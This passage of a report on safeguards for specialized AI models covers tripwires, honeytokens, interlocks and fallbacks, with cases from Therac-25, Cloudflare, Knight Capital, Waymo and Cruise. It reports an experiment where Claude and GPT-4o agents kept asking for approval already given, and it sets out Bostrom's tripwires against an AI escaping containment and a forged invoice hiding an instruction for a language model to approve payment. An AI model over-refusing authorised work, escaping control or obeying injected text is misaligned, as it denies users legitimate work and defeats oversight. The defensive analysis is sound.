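| Florida, September | Anthropic's automated monitoring | Anthropic's human review team, to law enforcement |
| South Korea, December | Not established | Reportedly Anthropic, to the FBI, which informed Korean police |

The Katzrin case does not clearly belong in the table. Khan's article links it to Claude, but Israelinfo's Russian-language report *Житель Кацрина обсуждал с ChatGPT убийство жены и был арестован* names ChatGPT and presumes that OpenAI passed on the warning. The Jerusalem Post does not name the chatbot and says police have not explained how the conversation reached them.

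Claude's own answers are consistent with this, but they are weaker evidence because a chatbot can be wrong about its operator's procedures. Brinsa describes a November 2026 study by Susan Ariel Aaronson and Michael Moreno, published by a Canadian think tank, in which two versions of Claude answered that they had no way to flag or report a conversation. In the same study, a model from the Chinese company Baidu said that human moderators would review threats in real time, although the service's English-language terms state that the operator has no duty to review anything.

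Brinsa criticizes Anthropic for not publishing who decides on referrals, how quickly, or by what threshold, but does not object to the two American referrals themselves. Anthropic's privacy policy lets the company disclose user data if it sincerely and reasonably thinks that doing so is needed to avert serious harm. Outsiders don't know how many conversations the monitoring flags or how many of those the staff dismiss, so they cannot calculate the precision of either the monitoring or the staff review. The three known referrals are little help in estimating precision, because referrals become public mainly when police act on them.

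Human review can also be slow. In San Francisco, more than three days passed between the message and the call to the police, which would have been far too long if the man had meant it. An automatic report would have arrived within seconds, but automatic reporting would also send police to the homes of people who were joking, writing fiction or keeping a diary. The Kenwood case shows how badly that can go, even when trained staff have already dismissed the alarm.

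Banks already have a workable arrangement for handling alarms from specialized models. In the United States, monitoring software flags unusual transactions, bank employees investigate them, and the law requires the bank to report those that remain suspicious to the Treasury Department. The model never contacts the authorities itself, but the bank cannot simply ignore its alarms. An invoice company could copy part of this by sending each alarm to an internal auditor as well as the department handling the invoice, so that a manager who pays a bribe is not the only person to see it. This will fail if the whole company is corrupt, in which case only a legal duty to report or an outside inspection would help.

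## Tripwires: fixed conditions with responses decided in advance

Most alarms have no effect until someone interprets them. A tripwire doesn't need interpretation, because its designer decides in advance what triggers it and what happens next. For example, the invoice company might adopt a rule that any payment over €10,000 is held if the supplier's bank account changed in the previous 24 hours, and that the supplier is asked to confirm the new account through the contact details from before the change.

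A fraud score becomes a tripwire only when the company fixes a threshold and a response in advance. Otherwise, if a model gives an invoice 68 out of 100, someone still has to decide whether 68 is high and what to do about it. Even with a fixed threshold, retraining the model may change which invoices score above it, while the bank-account rule would still cover the same invoices.

### Interlocks and bait

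An interlock is a mechanism that stops a machine from running in a dangerous state, such as a switch that cuts the power when someone opens the cover. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that went into service in 1983, became the standard example of what can happen without one. Its manufacturer, AECL, removed the hardware interlocks and relied on the computer to shut the machine down if it detected danger, according to Hackaday's *Killed by a Machine* (2015).

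*An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes six known accidents, some of them fatal, in which the Therac-25 gave massive radiation overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. *The Therac-25 Incidents* reports that the older Therac-20 had the same software error implicated in two of the deaths, but its hardware interlocks limited the harm. AECL's corrective measures included a hardware circuit that halts the beam after a single pulse if the radiation is unsafe. Because the circuit measures the radiation itself, it can protect patients from undiscovered software errors.

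In computer security, a tripwire is often bait. Cliff Stoll of the Lawrence Berkeley laboratory was investigating hackers who wanted to sell defence information to the KGB, and he planted files to keep the hackers online long enough to trace their connection. In *Honeyfiles*, Yuill, Zappe and colleagues (2004) turned the idea into an automatic alarm. A user marks a file that nobody has a reason to open, perhaps one named "passwords.txt", and the file server emails the user if anyone opens it. The alarm doesn't depend on how the intruder got in, so it can detect attacks that use methods new to the defenders.

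The bait can also be a single record. Symantec's *Honeytokens* (2003) gives the example of a hospital that adds a fake medical record for "John F. Kennedy" to its database. No patient has that name, so an employee who opens the record is probably snooping. Such traps produce few alarms. Spitzner's *HoneyTokens* uses illustrative numbers to compare them with ordinary security systems, which might produce 5,000 alerts a day to a trap's five or ten.

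An invoice company could add fictitious suppliers to its supplier list. No real business sends invoices in their names, so an invoice in one of those names suggests that somebody has stolen the list. If 100 of 2,000 entries are fictitious, a thief who sends invoices in ten names picked at random has about a 40% chance of using at least one fictitious name. The trap misses every fraudster who doesn't use the list, but it largely avoids the base-rate problem, because almost none of the 99,990 honest invoices a day can trigger it.

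Even bait files can cause false alarms. When an employee browses a folder, Windows may open its files to display previews, and Rapid7's *Honey Files* warns that the alarm can't distinguish this from a person opening them on purpose. Symantec points out that someone who opens a bait file may be confused, so a company should look for other evidence before accusing anyone.

### Tripwires on inputs and on capabilities

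The philosopher Nick Bostrom applied the idea to advanced AI in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), which describes tripwires as devices that respond automatically when an AI's containment fails or the AI tries to do something forbidden. John Danaher, summarising the chapter for the IEET, a technology-ethics institute, lists three types. A behavioural tripwire detects an attempt to escape, such as a radio signal from an isolated computer. An ability tripwire responds to unexpected skills or unusually fast improvement. A content tripwire responds to suspicious changes in the AI's internal processing, such as how it represents its goals. In each case the response is to shut the project down.

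Bostrom's tripwires could also include bait. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group guide to the book, describes testing the AI without its knowledge and tempting it into an action that would reveal bad intentions. According to Danaher, Bostrom's two main doubts were that an advanced AI might defeat a tripwire in a way nobody anticipated, and that developers might weaken tripwires that kept interrupting their work. An invoice model won't try to defeat its tripwires, but a payments team that gets daily complaints about held payments may well be tempted to raise the limit.

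In AI policy, "tripwire" often has a different meaning. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) uses it for a dangerous capability, such as being able to advise a non-expert on producing and releasing a catastrophic biological weapon. The developer commits in advance to having certain protections in place if a model has this capability, and to delaying the model if the protections aren't ready. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024), which proposes AIs whose only final goal is to be shut down, also uses the term for monitoring dangerous capabilities.

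A capability tripwire concerns what a model can do, so the developer tests the model instead of checking every input. A protein design model could have both kinds of tripwire. The developer might use a capability test to decide whether to release the model, and a tripwire on inputs might stop the released model from designing a binder for a listed target. An invoice model probably wouldn't meet Karnofsky's criteria, which call for threats that could cause more than $10 billion in damage.

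Karnofsky also criticizes company policies for vague conditions, such as whether a model provides "meaningfully improved assistance", because they leave a lot of room for interpretation. Tripwires on inputs can be vague in the same way. For example, "a large payment" can't serve as a condition until the company names an amount.

### Designing the bank-account tripwire

Suppose the bank-account rule holds 30 payments a day, three of them fraudulent. One alarm in ten is correct, compared with fewer than one in a hundred for the fraud alarm in the earlier example. But the rule misses the other seven frauds because it checks only for a change in the supplier's record, which is a sign of only one type of fraud. It would not catch a bribe paid to a consultant's usual account, for example.

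A fraudster who knows the rule can also wait 25 hours, or split a €45,000 invoice into five invoices of €9,000. The company could close both gaps by measuring something more closely tied to the fraud, such as the total amount due to any account that has never received a payment, but then each new supplier's first large invoice would trigger the tripwire.

The tripwire adds little if it fails in the same cases as the model. The silent model in the invoice example lets four of the ten daily frauds through. If the tripwire catches 30% of frauds whether or not the model catches them, it stops 1.2 of those four on average. If it read account numbers from the same faulty scans as the model, it might stop none of them.

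Nuclear engineers call this a common-cause failure. In 1969, American regulators asked reactor manufacturers to check their designs for it, according to the NRC, the US nuclear regulator. A reactor's protection system automatically shuts the reactor down when it senses certain conditions. The NRC's list of American design criteria includes one on the system's independence and another on its separation from the controls.

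The rule also fails if the fraudster can edit the record it checks. An employee who can change a supplier's bank account and backdate the change can avoid triggering the tripwire. Yuill and colleagues put their alarm on the file server because an intruder who had taken over a user's computer could find or disable an alarm on it. The company could similarly keep the log of account changes in a system that payment staff can read but not edit, and require two people to approve any change to the rule.

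A tripwire can stop working without anyone noticing, which is one reason to test it regularly. OpenAI's *Quickstart* for a package of safety checks explains that if a check crashes, the software by default reports that the tripwire was not triggered and continues. Developers have to turn on a strict mode for a crash to raise an error. A team that doesn't know about the default may believe the software has checked every input.

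When a tripwire's alarms are usually false, the response should do little harm if nothing is wrong. At 5% annual interest, holding a €20,000 payment for a day costs the supplier about €2.74. If one held payment in ten is fraudulent and the supplier's reply always exposes the fraud, each hold prevents an average loss of €2,000. Reporting the supplier to the police would be out of proportion, because nine in ten held payments are honest. A response can also do more damage than the fault that triggers it. In 2025, a file at the internet company Cloudflare exceeded a fixed limit, and the response took many websites down.

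An independent tripwire also costs more, and a small risk may not justify the expense. Under NRC guidance, most non-power nuclear facilities, such as research reactors, can pose an acceptably small risk even if their protection systems are not separate from other systems. A company that uses its model only to pay invoices for office supplies could reasonably run the tripwire on the same server as the model.

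### Should the check be inside the model or beside it?

An external rule covers only the dangers its designer foresaw. Leveson and Turner write that most computer-related accidents come from errors in the requirements, such as omissions, rather than from coding errors like those in the Therac-25. A team that overlooked a danger when it specified the model will probably overlook it again when it writes the tripwires. A trained model can learn patterns that nobody wrote down, such as a normal amount combined with an unusual invoice number and a slightly altered supplier name.

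An internal check also runs wherever the model runs, whereas someone has to install an external check in every pipeline. In OpenAI's software for building agents, input checks run only for the first agent in a chain, and output checks run only for the agent that gives the final answer. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* therefore advises developers to put a check next to each tool that has side effects, such as one that cancels an order. For the invoice company, that tool would be the program that sends the money.

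External rules take work to write and maintain. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian estimate that a small team could quickly write rules for an agent with a limited set of tools. But with hundreds of different interfaces, deciding on the rules becomes its own governance problem and requires experts from outside the engineering team.

The main argument for an external check is that one flaw can disable both a model and its internal check. The Therac-25's computer, for example, controlled the machine and also had to detect dangerous settings. Similarly, the flaw that made the invoice model wrong about the ship invoice also made it 99.9% confident that the invoice was honest, so a check on the model's confidence would let the invoice through. A separate rule that held every payment above €1 million would stop it, even if the rule's designer had never thought about ships.

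Tripwires also help against manipulation. Wording that makes the model score a forged invoice as genuine may also suppress the model's internal warning, but it can't alter the company's own record of when the supplier's bank account changed.

An external check isn't necessarily independent of the model it monitors. In OpenAI's example of a tripwire, a second language model judges whether a customer is asking for help with maths homework, and the software halts the run if so. The developer has fixed the response in advance, but the condition still depends on a learned judgement. If both models have similar training, they may both misjudge the same unusual message. Giving the check different information usually matters more than running it outside the main model.

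For most specialized models, an external tripwire is better for serious dangers that the designers can describe precisely, because they can read exactly what the rule does and test it separately. An internal check is useful for inputs that nobody anticipated. A company can use both by letting either hold a payment and neither override the other, but it then has to handle false alarms from both.

### Testing instructions against enforced checks

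Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian's experiment compared a policy that a model has to follow by itself with checks that run outside it. They argue that an AI agent should pause before an action if it finds one of three gaps:

| Gap | Example from the experiment | Invoice equivalent | Appropriate response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification: required information is missing | A user requests a bonus for Sarah, but two employees have that name. | The invoice has no account number. | Ask for the missing information. |
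| Verification: the agent can't confirm the state of the system | A server may not have restarted. | The bank hasn't confirmed the payment. | Make one limited check, then continue or hand the case over. |
| Authority: nobody has approved this particular action | A user requests a $5,000 bonus without the explicit approval that the rules require. | Nobody has approved the purchase. | Request approval, stating exactly what will happen. |

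The experiment had 144 scenarios, of which 120 were hazardous because of one of these gaps. In the other 24, the user had explicitly authorised the action. Agents based on seven models worked in a simulated personnel office and server department under three conditions.

In the baseline condition, the agents' instructions contained no policy on pausing and told them not to delay. In the second condition, the instructions asked them to avoid guessing unclear details and to make sure that the user wanted any sensitive action. The third condition kept this policy and added three checks in code:

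1. Before an action, the code confirms that every required field is present.
2. A separate copy of GPT-4o reads the conversation and judges whether the user has approved the action. If not, the code blocks it.
3. After an action, the code checks up to five times, half a second apart, whether the records have changed as expected.

The check for missing fields is a tripwire in the strict sense, while the approval check links a learned judgement to a fixed response. The table gives the results for the baseline, the written policy and the enforced checks, in that order:

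| Model | Hazardous scenarios blocked, of 120 | Authorised tasks completed, of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64 → 100 → 108 | 19 → 1 → 22 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 82 → 93 → 108 | 17 → 19 → 20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61 → 76 → 105 | 22 → 20 → 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 83 → 91 → 109 | 6 → 1 → 18 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 74 → 91 → 108 | 7 → 2 → 19 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96 → 98 → 109 | 11 → 15 → 22 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89 → 93 → 106 | 13 → 16 → 20 |

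With the enforced checks, the agents blocked 87.5% to 91% of hazardous scenarios and completed 75% to 92% of authorised tasks. The differences in safety between models almost disappeared. Llama, which was the weakest at blocking hazards without the checks, blocked only four fewer scenarios than the best model.

A model has to interpret a written policy, and the results varied widely. GPT-4o and the two Claude models treated the policy as overriding the user's approval, so they kept asking for confirmation the user had already given. A check written in code runs on every attempted action, however the model interprets its instructions. It also always names the condition that was not met, so another program can respond appropriately. In the baseline condition, Llama gave a specific reason only 49% of the time when it blocked an action.

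The comparison does not isolate the effect of enforced checks, because Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian also instructed agents in that condition to proceed without asking again if the user had already approved the action. Asking again was the mistake GPT-4o and the Claude models were making, so the instruction may explain much of their recovery on authorised tasks. A fourth condition with the instruction but without the enforced checks would have shown how much. The evidence that the checks help block hazards is stronger, because an instruction to proceed is unlikely to make agents block more of them. Llama completed fewer authorised tasks with the checks than without them, so enforcement can also reduce usability.

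The figures for blocked hazards may also be too high, because they include warnings that an action could not be verified, and such a warning may come after the action has run. But Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian attribute the remaining 9% to 12.5% to agents that declined on their own before the code could intervene. If that is right, many of these "unblocked" cases involved no hazardous action, and the scoring failed to recognise the refusal.

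The sample is also small. The 144 scenarios consist of 24 originals and five paraphrases of each, so the 24 authorised tasks probably come from only four originals. Even if all 24 tasks were independent, a score of 22 would be compatible with a true completion rate from 73% to 99%.

The experiment provides little evidence about attacks, although resistance to manipulation is one of the main arguments for enforcement. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian recommend showing the approval judge only the user's latest message, so that malicious text elsewhere can't mislead it. In the experiment, however, the judge read the whole conversation, and they report no separate results for attacks.

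A fraud model usually has no written instructions to misinterpret, so the sharp drop in authorised tasks under the written policy doesn't apply to it. The enforced checks carry over better because they don't depend on how the model works. They may be easier to build for invoices, because the company's software can look for a matching purchase order instead of using a language model to judge whether a conversation contains approval.

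## What happens after a model declines when nobody is watching

When a model abstains, the invoice is still undecided, so the value of abstaining depends on the fallback. In the earlier example, the abstaining version left 150 invoices a day without an answer, five of them fraudulent. As before, paying a fraudulent invoice costs $2,000, blocking an honest one costs $100, and holding one for review costs $20. If the software pays all 150, the company loses $10,000. If it blocks them all, the company loses $14,500. If it holds them for a reviewer who makes no mistakes, the company spends $3,000. If the reviewer misses three of the five frauds, the total rises to $9,000, still less than the loss from paying them all.

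### Choosing a fallback

A reviewer isn't the only alternative to paying or blocking everything. The table gives six fallbacks for the invoice company:

| Fallback | What happens to the invoice | When it works well | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail open | The software pays it. | Mistakes are cheap or easy to undo, or delay does more harm than a mistake. | Anyone who can make the model abstain gets paid. |
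| Fail closed | The software blocks it. | The action is hard to undo and waiting is cheap. | Honest suppliers go unpaid. |
| Fail stale | The last version of the model known to work scores it. | A recent update is faulty. | The old version misses new kinds of fraud. |
| Simpler rule | The software pays it if, say, it is under €500 and matches a purchase order. | A few fixed conditions settle most cases. | The rule ignores everything else about the invoice. |
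| Stronger model | A larger or better-informed model scores it. | More computation or information would help. | Both models may make the same mistake. |
| Queue | The software holds it until someone reviews it. | Waiting is cheap and reviewers have time. | Cases arrive faster than reviewers clear them. |

If nobody reviews a queued invoice by its due date, the software still has to either pay it or block it, so every queue needs a second fallback.

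Let $p$ be the share of frauds among the unanswered invoices. Paying them all is cheaper than blocking them all when

$$2000\,p < 100\,(1-p), \qquad \text{or} \qquad p < \frac{100}{2100} \approx 4.8\%.$$

Here $p$ is 5/150, or 3.3%, so paying is slightly cheaper than blocking. If eight of the 150 invoices were fraudulent, blocking would be cheaper. Both rates are hundreds of times the 0.01% fraud rate among all invoices, because the model abstains on the cases nearest its cut-off. A company deciding whether to fail open therefore needs the fraud rate among abstentions rather than the overall rate.

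When the model crashes and leaves all 100,000 invoices unchecked, the overall fraud rate applies. Paying them all would cost about $20,000 for the day, while blocking them all would cost about $10 million. A company with eight frauds among its 150 abstentions should therefore block an invoice when the model abstains, but pay it when the model is down. The exception is when an attacker can cause the crash and send forged invoices while it lasts.

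To follow such a policy, the next program has to be able to determine which of the two happened. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)*, a draft standard for work that people share with AI agents, lists this as a requirement (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026).

### Irreversible actions and harmful delays

If the company is unsure about a payment, it should usually choose the action it can still reverse. For a bank transfer, that means holding the payment, because the company can release it at any time, but money is hard to recover once a fraudster has moved it on. For a card purchase, it may mean charging the card, since the merchant can refund the customer later.

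A hold is reversible only for a while. One day's delay costs a supplier a few euros in interest, but two months' delay may put a small supplier out of business, and paying the invoice after that doesn't repair the damage. Some invoices can't wait even a day, for example if a hospital's oxygen supplier has threatened to stop deliveries. The designer therefore needs to work out what happens to each case if nobody acts on it for an hour, and for a month.

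### The day every visitor looked like a bot

Cloudflare carries traffic for many websites and passes each request through a program called a proxy. Part of the proxy is a specialized model that gives each request a bot score, which website owners use in rules that block bots. The model needs a file listing its features, the traits it bases the score on. Cloudflare replaces this file every few minutes so the model can keep up with new bots.

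On 18 November 2025, a change to database permissions filled the file with duplicate entries, according to Cloudflare's post-mortem (2025). The model normally used about 60 features, but the new file exceeded the proxy's limit of 200. Cloudflare was moving customers from an old version of the proxy to a new one at the time, and the two versions failed in different ways.

The newer proxy crashed, so visitors to the sites behind it got error pages. The older proxy kept running but gave every request a score of zero. A low score means a request probably came from a bot, so sites that used the score to block bots turned away many real people. Sites that didn't use the score in their rules were not affected.

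The loud failure did more damage, but it was much easier to notice. The first errors reached customers at 11:28, and an automated test detected the problem three minutes later. Engineers still needed about two hours to be confident that the file was the cause. Only part of the database was producing bad files, so the network kept recovering and failing again, and the team suspected an attack. Most traffic was flowing normally by 14:30.

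If the older proxy had been the only one, the fault might have lasted longer, because that proxy returned no errors and a real person blocked by a rule looks like a bot in the records. The people who were blocked could at least complain. If the default score had been high instead of zero, bots would have got in everywhere and no visitor would have had a reason to object. An alarm on the whole stream of scores would have caught either fault quickly, because real traffic never gets the same score on every request.

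The silent failure was also better for services that didn't use bot scores. For this reason, engineers switched two of Cloudflare's own services to the older proxy at 13:05, which reduced the damage before anyone had repaired the file.

Other Cloudflare products failed in ways better suited to their purposes. Access, which controls who can log in to a company's internal applications, rejected most new logins, which was inconvenient but let nobody in without authentication. The email filter lost one source of sender reputation data and kept running with slightly worse spam detection, and Cloudflare found no critical effect on customers.

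Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), a plan published a month later, identifies two points where a sensible default would probably have protected customers. The program that read the file could have used validated defaults, though it would have lost some recent fine-tuning. The proxy could have let traffic through when its bot module failed.

Cloudflare finished the redesign in 2026. If the proxy can't read a new file, it now keeps using the old one, which the company calls failing stale. If no old file is available, the bot check fails open. For other products, engineers decided case by case whether reduced protection was better than no service. New files also go to a small share of traffic first, and the system withdraws them automatically if problems appear.

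Keeping the previous version when a new one fails works well here because an hour-old bot model is nearly as good as the current one. But this only helps with faults the software can recognize. A file of the right size with the wrong contents would load normally and replace the good one, although the gradual release might then reveal the problem. The old version also becomes less effective as bots change, so someone needs a warning if it stays in use for long.

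An invoice company could keep last week's fraud model ready in the same way, in case an update makes the new one abstain on everything. This wouldn't help with a single strange invoice, such as the one for the ship, because last week's model would probably abstain on it too.

### Ninety-seven unread emails

Cloudflare's engineers started work within minutes of the first test failure. The trading firm Knight Capital had an hour and a half of warning before its software failed but did not act, according to the US securities regulator's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (SEC, 2013). The software was an ordinary program, not an AI model.

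When Knight Capital updated the router that sent its orders to stock exchanges, a technician failed to copy the new code to one of eight servers. From about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August 2012, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that identified an error in the router. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. When the market opened at 9:30, obsolete code on the eighth server began sending orders without counting the shares it had already traded. In 45 minutes it turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million trades, and Knight lost over $460 million.

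The account that collected the unwanted shares had a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop the router. Knight's main risk monitor relied on people watching a screen, and the screen didn't display the limits. The router in effect failed open, meaning it kept sending orders, because nobody had given it any other fallback. Halting the eighth server until someone had read one of the emails would have delayed some customers' orders, a trivial harm compared with losing $460 million.

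### Waymo's robotaxis in a blackout

On 20 December 2025, a blackout in San Francisco tested a fallback that did involve people. A substation fire cut power to nearly a third of the city, including many of its traffic lights. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. Sometimes, however, a car abstains and sends a request to a remote employee to confirm that it is safe to proceed. The request joins a queue, and the car waits at the junction until the reply arrives.

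Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the outage also caused a spike in confirmation requests, and the resulting backlog delayed replies and added to the congestion. Waymo (2026) later told its state regulator that some signals were already dark at noon, and that the cars had no notable trouble with them for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m. the number of requests rose far above normal, and the company suspended its service at 5:55.

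Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which a car seemed unable to continue without help. In more than 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself; in the rest, people had to move it. Waymo points out that some of the stops were due to ordinary congestion rather than dark signals.

The 96% success rate measures only what happened to the cars. Much of the harm fell on people who had never ordered a taxi. According to SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), a stationary Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Another fully blocked a street that a fire crew needed, and a third was in the way when firefighters arrived at the burning substation at 2:20 p.m., well before the surge in requests. One public transport vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes.

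The city's emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent over two and a half hours on the line, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. Suspending the service didn't immediately help. Most of the incidents that SFMTA could identify came in between 6 and 8 p.m., because the cars already on the street still had to leave.

Each request for confirmation was reasonable on its own. Waymo says it introduced the requests as a precaution in its early deployment, and that they had worked in smaller outages. But this time, one failed substation led hundreds of cars to request confirmation for the same reason. Abstentions that share a cause arrive together, and are most likely to do so when the people who handle them are already busy. The city's emergency line received about 40% more calls than usual that day.

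Fortune (2025) quotes Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, who saw no sign of a software failure in the cars and called the episode an "operational management failure". Smith's *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* suggests that mishandling the queue may have made the delays worse than a staff shortage alone would have. Some cars were blocking each other, so staff may have needed to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car's request separately.

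Smith also questions whether stopping in a live traffic lane should count as a safe fallback. The car industry distinguishes level 4 vehicles, which can reach a safe state without human help, from level 3 vehicles, which rely on a person to take over. In Smith's view, a car arguably belongs in level 3 if it pauses in traffic where a human driver would not. The distinction would matter even more in an earthquake, which could cut both the power and the cars' connection to the remote staff.

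Waymo has since made two changes to address the shared cause. A sudden rise in requests about dark signals now triggers an internal alert, so the company can respond sooner. Staff can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives every car there the information it would otherwise have to request at each junction. This is better than making the cars less cautious, because the information gives them good reason to proceed.

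According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, Waymo apologized at a city hearing in March 2026 and described a new system for prioritizing urgent problems. But it declined to disclose how many remote staff it has per car or when it would increase its capacity, so outsiders can't tell how large a surge it could now handle. A marker for blackouts also doesn't help with other problems, such as flooding. In November 2026, Waymo paused its San Francisco service again when several cars could not get through flooded streets and caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*).

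### A robotaxi that should have waited

A car that clears the road when something goes wrong avoids blocking ambulances, but it can also hurt people. Cruise, another robotaxi company, designed its cars to pull over after many kinds of collision. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked but ran over her and stopped. It then pulled over towards the side of the road, dragging her underneath it for about 20 feet.

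According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, and its planned response to a side impact was to pull over. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reconstructs the timing from an outside investigation. The car stood still for about a twentieth of a second before it moved again. Remote staff connected to it within five seconds of the impact, when it was already pulling over. The car never recognized that a person was underneath it. It stopped for good about nine seconds after the impact because a slipping wheel had triggered a separate fault response.

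The car was trying to reach what the industry calls a "minimal risk condition". Koopman notes that the term means only a stable stop, and the risk need not be minimal. The car was also relying on the same mistaken view of the collision that had made a fallback necessary. Koopman argues that it should not have moved without approval from the remote staff.

A Waymo car at a dark junction did more harm with every minute it stood there, while pausing the Cruise car for a few seconds would have done almost no harm and given a person time to look. Cruise responded with a software update that, the company says, would have kept the car where it was.

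### Thirteen reviewers and a new invoice format

Abstentions that share a cause can also overwhelm a queue of invoices. Suppose the fraud model now abstains on 1% of the 100,000 daily invoices, or 1,000 cases, and each reviewer can clear 80 a day. The company hires 13 reviewers, who can clear 1,040 cases a day.

If the abstentions were independent, this would nearly always be enough. The daily number would have a standard deviation of about 31, so the reviewers would fall behind on roughly one day in ten and soon catch up. But suppose the abstentions are slightly correlated, so that any two invoices have a correlation of $\rho$. With $n$ invoices and an abstention rate of $q$, the standard deviation is

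$$\sigma = \sqrt{n\,q\,(1-q)\,\bigl[1+(n-1)\rho\bigr]}.$$

A correlation of 0.001 is far too small to notice in any pair of invoices, but it raises the standard deviation of the daily case count from 31 to 316. About one day in six would then have more than 1,300 cases.

Suppose that a popular accounting program changes its invoice layout overnight, and the model abstains on 30% of the next day's invoices. That creates 30,000 cases in one day, or about 29 days' work for the whole team. Even if an engineer fixes the model by the following morning, 28,960 cases are left over. The usual 1,000 new cases still arrive each day, so the reviewers have time for only 40 old ones a day, and the backlog would take 724 days to clear. If they work through the cases in order of arrival, each new one waits about four weeks at first.

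Hiring is a slow remedy, because clearing the backlog in ten days would take 49 reviewers, and the company would have to find and train 36 more while the invoices waited. Retries can also add to the load. When Cloudflare's network recovered, a backlog of login attempts and people retrying slowed its customer dashboard for most of an hour.

Because the cases share a cause, a reviewer could decide them together, much as Waymo now marks a whole region as blacked out. The reviewer could check 300 random invoices in the new layout and release the rest if all 300 are genuine. That result would only show, with 95% confidence, that the fraud rate is below about 1%. At 1%, around 290 of the 29,000 extra cases would be fraudulent. The sample is good evidence that the layout is legitimate but poor evidence about any particular invoice, so the company should still compare each bank account with the supplier's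 record before paying.

A simpler rule is to pay small invoices without a review, since a mistake on one costs little. Suppose 24,000 of the 30,000 invoices are for less than €500, and fraud among them is as rare as usual. Paying them all would let through two or three frauds and lose at most about €1,200, while reviewing them would take one person 300 working days. The team could review the remaining 6,000 in about six days. As with the bank-account tripwire, the company should also limit the total it pays to any one new account without a review.

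It is usually better to order the queue by how much expected loss a review would prevent, counting the supplier's losses from delay as well as the company's from fraud. Reviewing the oldest case first can leave a €40,000 invoice due tomorrow waiting behind a €40 one for paper. Ordering by expected loss could leave small cases waiting forever, so each one still needs a deadline and an automatic outcome.

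### Passing cases to a stronger model

A stronger model can absorb a surge much faster than people can. This arrangement is known as a cascade: a cheap model answers the easy cases and passes the others to an expensive one. If the cheap model costs $c_1$ per case, the expensive one costs $c_2$, and the cheap one abstains on a share $a$ of cases, the average cost per case is

$$c_1 + a\,c_2.$$

Suppose the fraud model costs $0.001 per invoice and a large general-purpose model costs $0.10. At an abstention rate of 1%, the cascade costs $200 a day, compared with $10,000 for sending every invoice to the large model. On the day of the new layout, the bill rises to $3,100, which is inconvenient but manageable. If each case takes 20 seconds and the company can run 50 at a time, the large model can process all 30,000 cases in under three and a half hours.

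Whether a larger model can help depends on why the fraud model abstained. If the document had a new layout, a larger model trained on many kinds of document can probably read it. It is unlikely to help with the possible duplicate for €480, because it would have only the same fields to read. That case needs the delivery records, and with those a simple rule might work just as well.

The large model's general accuracy is also a poor guide to its accuracy here, because it receives only the cases the fraud model couldn't handle. A company should test it on a sample of those cases before relying on it. General ability also doesn't guarantee good judgement about what to stop, as LatchBio's biology tests showed.

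Forwarding cases to a general-purpose language model can create a new weakness, because that model reads the invoice's text and may follow instructions hidden in it, unlike a model that only scores a dozen numerical fields. A forger could make an invoice odd enough that the fraud model abstains, and include a sentence telling the large model to approve it. The company can reduce this risk by keeping the bank-account tripwire in force regardless of the large model's output.

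The large model will sometimes need to abstain as well. If it settles 90% of the cases it receives, 100 are left on an ordinary day, and two reviewers can handle them. On the day of the new layout, 3,000 are left. The original 13 reviewers would need about three days to clear those. If the company has cut the team to the two it needs on ordinary days, they would need almost four weeks, even if no new cases arrived.

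## Training a model to abstain

A fallback is useless if the model never abstains, and ordinary scoring discourages abstention. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention. A model with a 10% chance of being right then earns 0.1 points on average by guessing and none by abstaining. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proves that abstaining is never the best response under such scoring, however unsure the model is. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks it lists grade answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". Developers who pick the highest-scoring version of a model will therefore tend to pick one that guesses.

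The usual training method for classifiers is less harmful. Its loss, cross-entropy, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the correct answer. If an invoice is fraudulent, a model that assigned 99% to "honest" has a loss of 4.6, while one that assigned 60% has a loss of 0.9. Training therefore favours a model that expresses its doubt as a probability, even if the company's software then discards that probability and always picks an answer.

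Language models are also first trained with cross-entropy. Developers then often apply reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce outputs that earn a reward. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* reprints OpenAI results in which GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before this stage and less so after it.

### How large should the penalty be?

To make abstention worthwhile, an error has to cost something. Suppose a right answer earns 1, an abstention earns 0 and an error loses $L$. If the model has a probability $p$ of being right, it should answer when

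$$p - (1-p)L > 0, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > \frac{L}{1+L}.$$

With $L = 0$, as in ordinary tests, the model should always guess. With $L = 1$, it should answer if it is more than 50% likely to be right. With $L = 24$, the threshold is 24/25, or 96%.

The invoice company needs the last figure. A wrong answer costs it $500 and an abstention costs $20, so compared with abstaining, a right answer saves $20 and a wrong one loses $480. Dividing both by 20 gives rewards of +1 and −24, which lead to the same decisions as Chow's rule.

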